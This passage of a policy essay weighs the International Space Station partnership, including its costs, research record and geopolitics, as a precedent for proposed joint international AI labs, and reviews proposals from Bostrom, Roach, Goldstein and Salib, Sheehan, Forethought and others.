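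In this respect, a joint AI lab would be more like CERN or ExoMars than the station. Its members could stop a training run without endangering anyone, and a government with its own chips and researchers could resume the work at home. Spreading the chips among the members would make leaving harder, but leaving could hardly create a risk like that of a crewed structure falling from orbit.

The station had no visible effect on the wider conflict. Russia annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine while its cosmonauts were living with Americans, and Rogozin threatened the partnership. The cooperation did not spread either. Plans for Russia to join NASA's Moon programme, Artemis, collapsed, and Roscosmos turned to China for lunar work, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal (2026). The station did keep the two agencies talking, which was useful, and in July 2026 they used that contact to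 discuss how to prevent collisions between their satellites.

### What the station cost

By 2022 NASA had spent about $118 billion on the station, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. This includes $11 billion for Space Station Freedom, $74 billion from 1994 to 2013, much of it for construction and shuttle flights, and $33 billion after that, but not the other partners' spending. NASA's total is nearly fifteen times the 1984 estimate, though the estimate covered much less and neither figure is adjusted for inflation. After the 1993 redesign, NASA expected to finish building the station for $17.4 billion, excluding shuttle flights.

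The programme's yearly cost has been steadier, at about $3 billion from 2013 to 2023. NASA had expected it to grow from $3 billion to nearly $4 billion by 2020, according to SpaceNews's summary of a 2014 audit, which found that costs had risen 26 percent in two years. The auditors thought even that forecast was optimistic. Support such as communications and astronaut training adds nearly $1 billion a year, which brings the total to about $4.1 billion, or 16 percent of NASA's budget.

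The station was due to retire in 2015. Congress extended its life to 2020 and then 2024, before President Joe Biden moved the date to 2030. NASA once planned to bring the station down with three Russian Progress ships. In June 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a special deorbit vehicle for $843 million, not counting the launch. Russian engines will still have to control the station until the final descent into the Pacific.

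NASA hopes to rent space on commercial stations afterwards and save $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year. It asked companies for proposals only in October 2026, as reported in KWBU's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). The bidders were already worried about the schedule and the budget, according to Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay* (2026).

### What the research produced

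By 2025 NASA had counted more than 4,000 experiments on the station and about 4,400 research publications. Its spending on the station to 2022 alone comes to more than $25 million per publication. This is a crude measure, because most of the money went on building, supplying and crewing the station, and a count of papers does not measure their quality. For fiscal 2025 NASA identified $261 million for research and technology demonstrations on the station, less than a tenth of the programme's yearly cost.

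The station's best-known physics experiment is the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a particle detector that astronauts attached to the outside of the station in 2011. It has found more high-energy positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, than physicists expected from ordinary cosmic-ray collisions. The surplus could come from dark matter or from the spinning remnants of dead stars, and the data have not yet settled the question. Chinese institutes helped build the detector, even though China was excluded from the partnership.

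In 2018 researchers used the station's Cold Atom Lab to make the first Bose-Einstein condensate in Earth orbit. This is a state of matter in which extremely cold atoms behave as one, and weightlessness lets researchers observe it for longer than they usually can on the ground. Medical studies on the station have shown how the body changes during long flights, and that hard exercise and a good diet can limit bone loss. The medical results matter mainly to people who want to send astronauts further into space.

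Physicists had doubted the scientific case from the start. In 1991 the American Physical Society's council declared that there was no adequate scientific justification for a permanently crewed station. In 2007 the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg called the ISS an "orbital turkey" that had produced no important science. His verdict now looks too harsh, because he spoke before the European and Japanese laboratories arrived and before the spectrometer flew. The objection to a permanent crew has held up better. Scientists operate the Cold Atom Lab from the ground, and the spectrometer collects its data automatically, although astronauts did repair its cooling system in a series of difficult spacewalks.

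Defenders reply that research was only one of the station's aims. Engineers learned to assemble a large structure in orbit and keep it running for decades. Auditors examined 619 types of replaceable part and found that about 588 had outlasted their planned lives. NASA's contracts for cargo and crew helped build an American commercial launch industry. The station also gave former enemies a reason to work together. These benefits are real, but having several aims makes the project hard to judge, because its supporters can answer a weak result on one aim by pointing to another.

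Supporters of keeping the station flying until 2032 have appealed to American leadership in space. The Senate committee wanted to avoid "ceding leadership to China before commercial stations are ready", according to Space.com's *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032*. One of the endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* (2026) came from a business group in the Houston area, where NASA manages the station and many people work on it. The group said the bill would keep the United States the "undisputed leader" in orbital research and human presence. A gap in American access to orbit might well be a loss, but neither argument depends on what two more years of experiments would find.

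A publicly funded AI lab could survive for similar reasons. Its data centres would bring contracts to particular districts, and politicians could defend it as a symbol of national standing long after its researchers had fallen behind. It would also fall behind faster than a space station, since it must keep buying new chips to study frontier AI. A budget that protects the jobs might be far too small for the research. Founders could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start which results would justify renewal, and by choosing reviewers whose own funding does not depend on the decision.

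## The station in proposals for joint AI research, up to 2026

Most people who propose a joint AI lab mention the station only briefly, in a list of successful collaborations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of highly advanced AI, groups it with CERN and the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA. But Bostrom thought a joint project to build superintelligence would be much harder because of its security implications. It would need very tight control, and its scientists might have to live cut off from the outside world until they finished.

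### How the argument developed

Proposals for joint AI research multiplied in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models. The paper compared the project to CERN and ITER rather than to the station. The United States, China, Russia and four other partners fund ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

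Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. The sixth model is joint research, and its usual examples are CERN, ITER, the station and the Human Genome Project. Bodies under the other models would build scientific or political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies or distribute the benefits of AI. Maas and Villalobos found few sustained critiques of the joint research model, even though one proposal would allow only an international consortium to develop the most advanced AI.

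Maas and Villalobos also repeat a factual error. They report that some authors, citing the station and the Human Genome Project as precedents, want every UN member state to belong to a joint AI project from the outset. Neither project had universal membership. Fifteen states signed the station's 1998 agreement, when the United Nations had 185 members, and China has never been a partner. The Human Genome Project's main sequencing centres were in six countries. Those who proposed universal membership hoped it would make conflict less likely, but the station can't be evidence for that, since it began among allies and later admitted one former enemy.

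Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a fuller case for joint AI research in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. CERN, the station and ITER all had high fixed costs, beyond the means of a university and even of some countries, so governments pooled their money. Training frontier models also takes expensive equipment, and governments could share a large computing cluster in the same way. All three projects also involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals. In an AI project, rivals could build trust by raising their investments in steps, each matching the other and withholding money if it had doubts about safety or security. The more a country invested, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size.

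The station's history gives some support for expanding cooperation in steps, since American astronauts worked aboard Mir before the United States and Russia joined their hardware in a shared station. But a partner's threat to withhold cooperation works only while that partner can manage without the other, and by 2005 NASA could not manage without Russia.

Sastry and colleagues did not recommend the idea, and warned that a joint project on this scale could be "one of the most radical expansions" of the power of international organisations in history. In the worst case an oppressive government might take it over, and nobody had yet designed a way of governing it that would satisfy everyone involved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that few governments would want to create such a project, because a successful one could become powerful compared with any one of its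 members. The station's founders did not have this worry, because a partner that took control of the whole station would have gained only a laboratory that was expensive to maintain.

Other writers give the station a minor role. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, an undated proposal, mentions it alongside dams as an example of multinational infrastructure, but prefers the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority.

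The economist Stephen Roach, unusually, bases a whole argument on the station. In *From Russia With Love* (2026), he argues that the partnership lasted because its design made each side need the other, the crews and controllers became friends, and leaving would have wasted a great deal of money. Roach wants the United States and China to create similar ties in AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion, through joint laboratories, shared datasets and staff with credentials that both countries recognise. He would also strengthen the two countries' science agreement, which is non-binding and needs renewing every five years.

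The station's history supports Roach's point about physical dependence. It gives less support to the claim that working together kept nationalism out, since Roscosmos published pictures of cosmonauts with separatist flags in 2022. The United States was also paying American companies to build a replacement for Soyuz rather than simply accepting its dependence on it.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that American and Chinese developers already train advanced AI models separately. Roach reasons that neither Russia nor the United States could have built or run the station alone, and that large AI projects call for partnership too. The American and Chinese governments would have to create that dependence on purpose, perhaps by putting the chips in one country and the staff who run them in the other, and each would have good reason to keep spare capacity at home.

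One reader replied to Roach that the station was a bounded project, whereas AI is also an industrial platform, a military capability and a source of economic power. This is a difference of degree, because docking and spacecraft control also have military uses. But no company's profits depended on owning a better space station than its competitors, and military planners did not expect the station to decide a war.

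### Who needs to share the cost?

Companies already pay the high fixed costs that were supposed to lead governments to collaborate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. NASA spent about $118 billion on the station over nearly four decades. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because NASA's isn't adjusted for inflation and the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses. But a joint lab with NASA's yearly station budget of about $4.1 billion would have only about 1 percent or less of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

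Training a single model can cost far less. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs to the government if they used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, a sixth of what NASA is paying SpaceX for the vehicle that will bring the station down. This rough estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the research before the final run. The largest models may also need several times as many operations.

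So cost gives the United States and China little reason to share a lab. It gives a stronger reason to universities and to countries that can't afford frontier research, which might reasonably pool their money. Doing so would bring them near the frontier, but they would have little influence over the companies and governments already there.

The low cost of a training run also weakens the argument that large joint investments would expose a hidden project. On the same assumptions, 30,000 chips could finish the run in a little over three months. A large country could put most of its public AI money into the joint lab and still have enough chips for a secret run, whereas nobody could have built a second space station in secret.

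### Copying and secret defection

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, treat easy copying as an advantage. Unlike a missile, an AI model can serve two countries at once, so a leader could let its rival catch up at almost no cost, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage. But the rival might not trust the offer, because a government could share an inferior model and keep a better one for itself. They therefore propose a joint lab so good that neither side has to worry about falling behind.

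The lab would merge one of the best American developers with one of the best Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it and pay enough to attract the top researchers. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split roughly equally the chips that run finished models (inference compute), since a country running 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be far behind.

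This plan addresses the problem of rivalry more directly than anything in the station's treaty, and Goldstein and Salib argue for it without relying on the station. But secret defection would still be possible. Copying would let a government take the joint lab's latest model and improve it in a closed facility, with help from researchers who had learned their methods at the lab. That government would start level with its partner and need only a small lead. The partner, knowing this, would be tempted to do the same.

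A second, secret effort would be hard to maintain if most of the chips and the best people were in the joint lab. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips outside it. This would be much of what an arms control agreement requires, so the two governments might ask what the lab added. Goldstein and Salib would answer that a shared lab keeps the benefits of AI, which an agreement to stop building it would give up. That argument has some force, but the inspections would still have to come first.

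### Export controls and private companies

In June 2026 the American government showed that it intends to guard advanced models closely. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes both cases and, as its title suggests, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

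Those controls affected finished models. Researchers in a joint lab would need much more sensitive access, because they would have to study models before release and often modify their weights. If the lab copied the station's rule that no partner has to break its own export laws, an official in Washington could cut off foreign researchers without violating the treaty. Congress could pass an exemption for the lab, but it has kept the Wolf Amendment since 2011 and seems unlikely to exempt a lab with Chinese members.

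Ownership is a further obstacle. NASA and Roscosmos commissioned the station's hardware, and companies built it under contract. In AI, companies own the leading models, employ the people who make them and compete for customers. Governments would have to buy those companies' cooperation or compel it. NASA's purchase of flights from SpaceX is encouraging because it shows that a public project can depend on a leading private company without owning it. But SpaceX keeps its designs when it sells NASA a seat, and a joint lab would often have to ask AI companies to share theirs.

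### Would safety research escape these problems?

Countries would have less to fight over in a lab that worked only on AI safety. Every country gains if models become more reliable, and companies may spend too little on research that also helps their competitors. Rivals have worked together on similar problems before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of checking compliance with a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests. The two countries were still competing in nuclear weapons at the time.

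That proposal moves between two kinds of verification. The first is checking that software does what its specification requires, which France's CompCert, one of the proposal's examples, does by mathematical proof. The second is checking on another country, which the nuclear experiment tested methods for. Any developer can use a proof tool, whoever made it, but equipment for inspecting a rival's data centres is useful only if both sides trust it, so they have a strong reason to design it together.

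Other safety research would face the same difficulties as a frontier lab. Ho and colleagues listed access to the best models as a main challenge, along with the risk of drawing safety experts away from the companies that need them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a joint project could spread technology with military uses and give leading labs an excuse to do less safety work of their own. It suggests strict membership rules, information security, and joint appointments that would let company researchers take part without leaving their jobs. A lab could also keep its projects separate and withhold the weights from outsiders. Outsiders could still do many kinds of testing, but could not study how a model works inside.

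Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledged in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. He proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. This rule is sensible, but nobody has a way to measure those percentages, and two governments could disagree about almost any interesting result.

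Some critics doubt that pooling researchers would produce the missing knowledge. Kaushik and Korda, whose objections Maas and Villalobos summarise, compared the idea unfavourably with the Manhattan Project. That project had a single goal, whereas AI safety researchers do not agree on what they are trying to achieve. The objection seems fair against a single large programme, since the station's engineers had a clear task and decades of experience with spacecraft. It is less of a problem for a lab that runs many small programmes.

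Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligence, argue against relying on international cooperation to build it safely. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a group of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. They also expect the head of an international lab to keep approving research, because officials find it awkward to keep refusing. For example, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after three delays, and the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a test after three unsuccessful attempts.

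Two cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show how often institutions refuse. The station also provides a counterexample. In June 2026 Roscosmos postponed a risky repair after NASA had sent most of the crew to shelter, so one partner can act as a check on another. But NASA could see that an air leak was growing. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a danger that researchers might not recognise until it was too late, and adding more governments would not solve that problem.

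### Rivals to the station model

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought took as their model Intelsat, the American-led venture that set up the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits.

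Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also proposes that the project have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it could slow down or pause for a few months if necessary. This is closer to the American-led alliance of 1988 than to the station that Russia joined. It is probably easier to negotiate than a partnership with China, but the members could not have a monopoly while China kept developing AI outside the project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and does not plan to take most of it further.

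Less ambitious alliances would share research but leave AI development where it is. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Stanford researchers for an institute for the United States and like-minded countries, and one by the open-source group LAION for a public computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Such a lab would avoid the hardest arguments about secrecy, and its members could probably agree on a budget. They would resemble CERN's founding members more than the station's partners, and the lab would do little about the rivalry that makes a joint lab with China attractive.

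Bostrom later proposed a different model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by a host government, and investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares. The plan suits an industry that companies already lead and doesn't require states to design a laboratory. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits but might have little say over security. The order to Anthropic showed that a host government can take a model off the market regardless of who owns the company.

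Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel" rather than a joint institution. The United States and China would each make their own systems safer out of self-interest, and would exchange warnings about emerging threats and methods of testing for them. Binding agreements would be a bonus. American officials would not have to trust a Chinese promise, but over several meetings they could learn whether their counterparts understood a risk and had thought seriously about it. Sheehan also opposes trading safety commitments for looser controls on chips, because he thinks safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted. Russia's entry into the station began with a roughly similar trade, over the engine technology for India.

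Sheehan's plan is the closest of these to what the two governments are doing. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. The dialogue had not begun when Sheehan wrote on 23 July. Joint research is much further off. The two countries renewed their science agreement for five years in December 2024, but Roach says the new version leaves out AI, along with work between universities and between companies.
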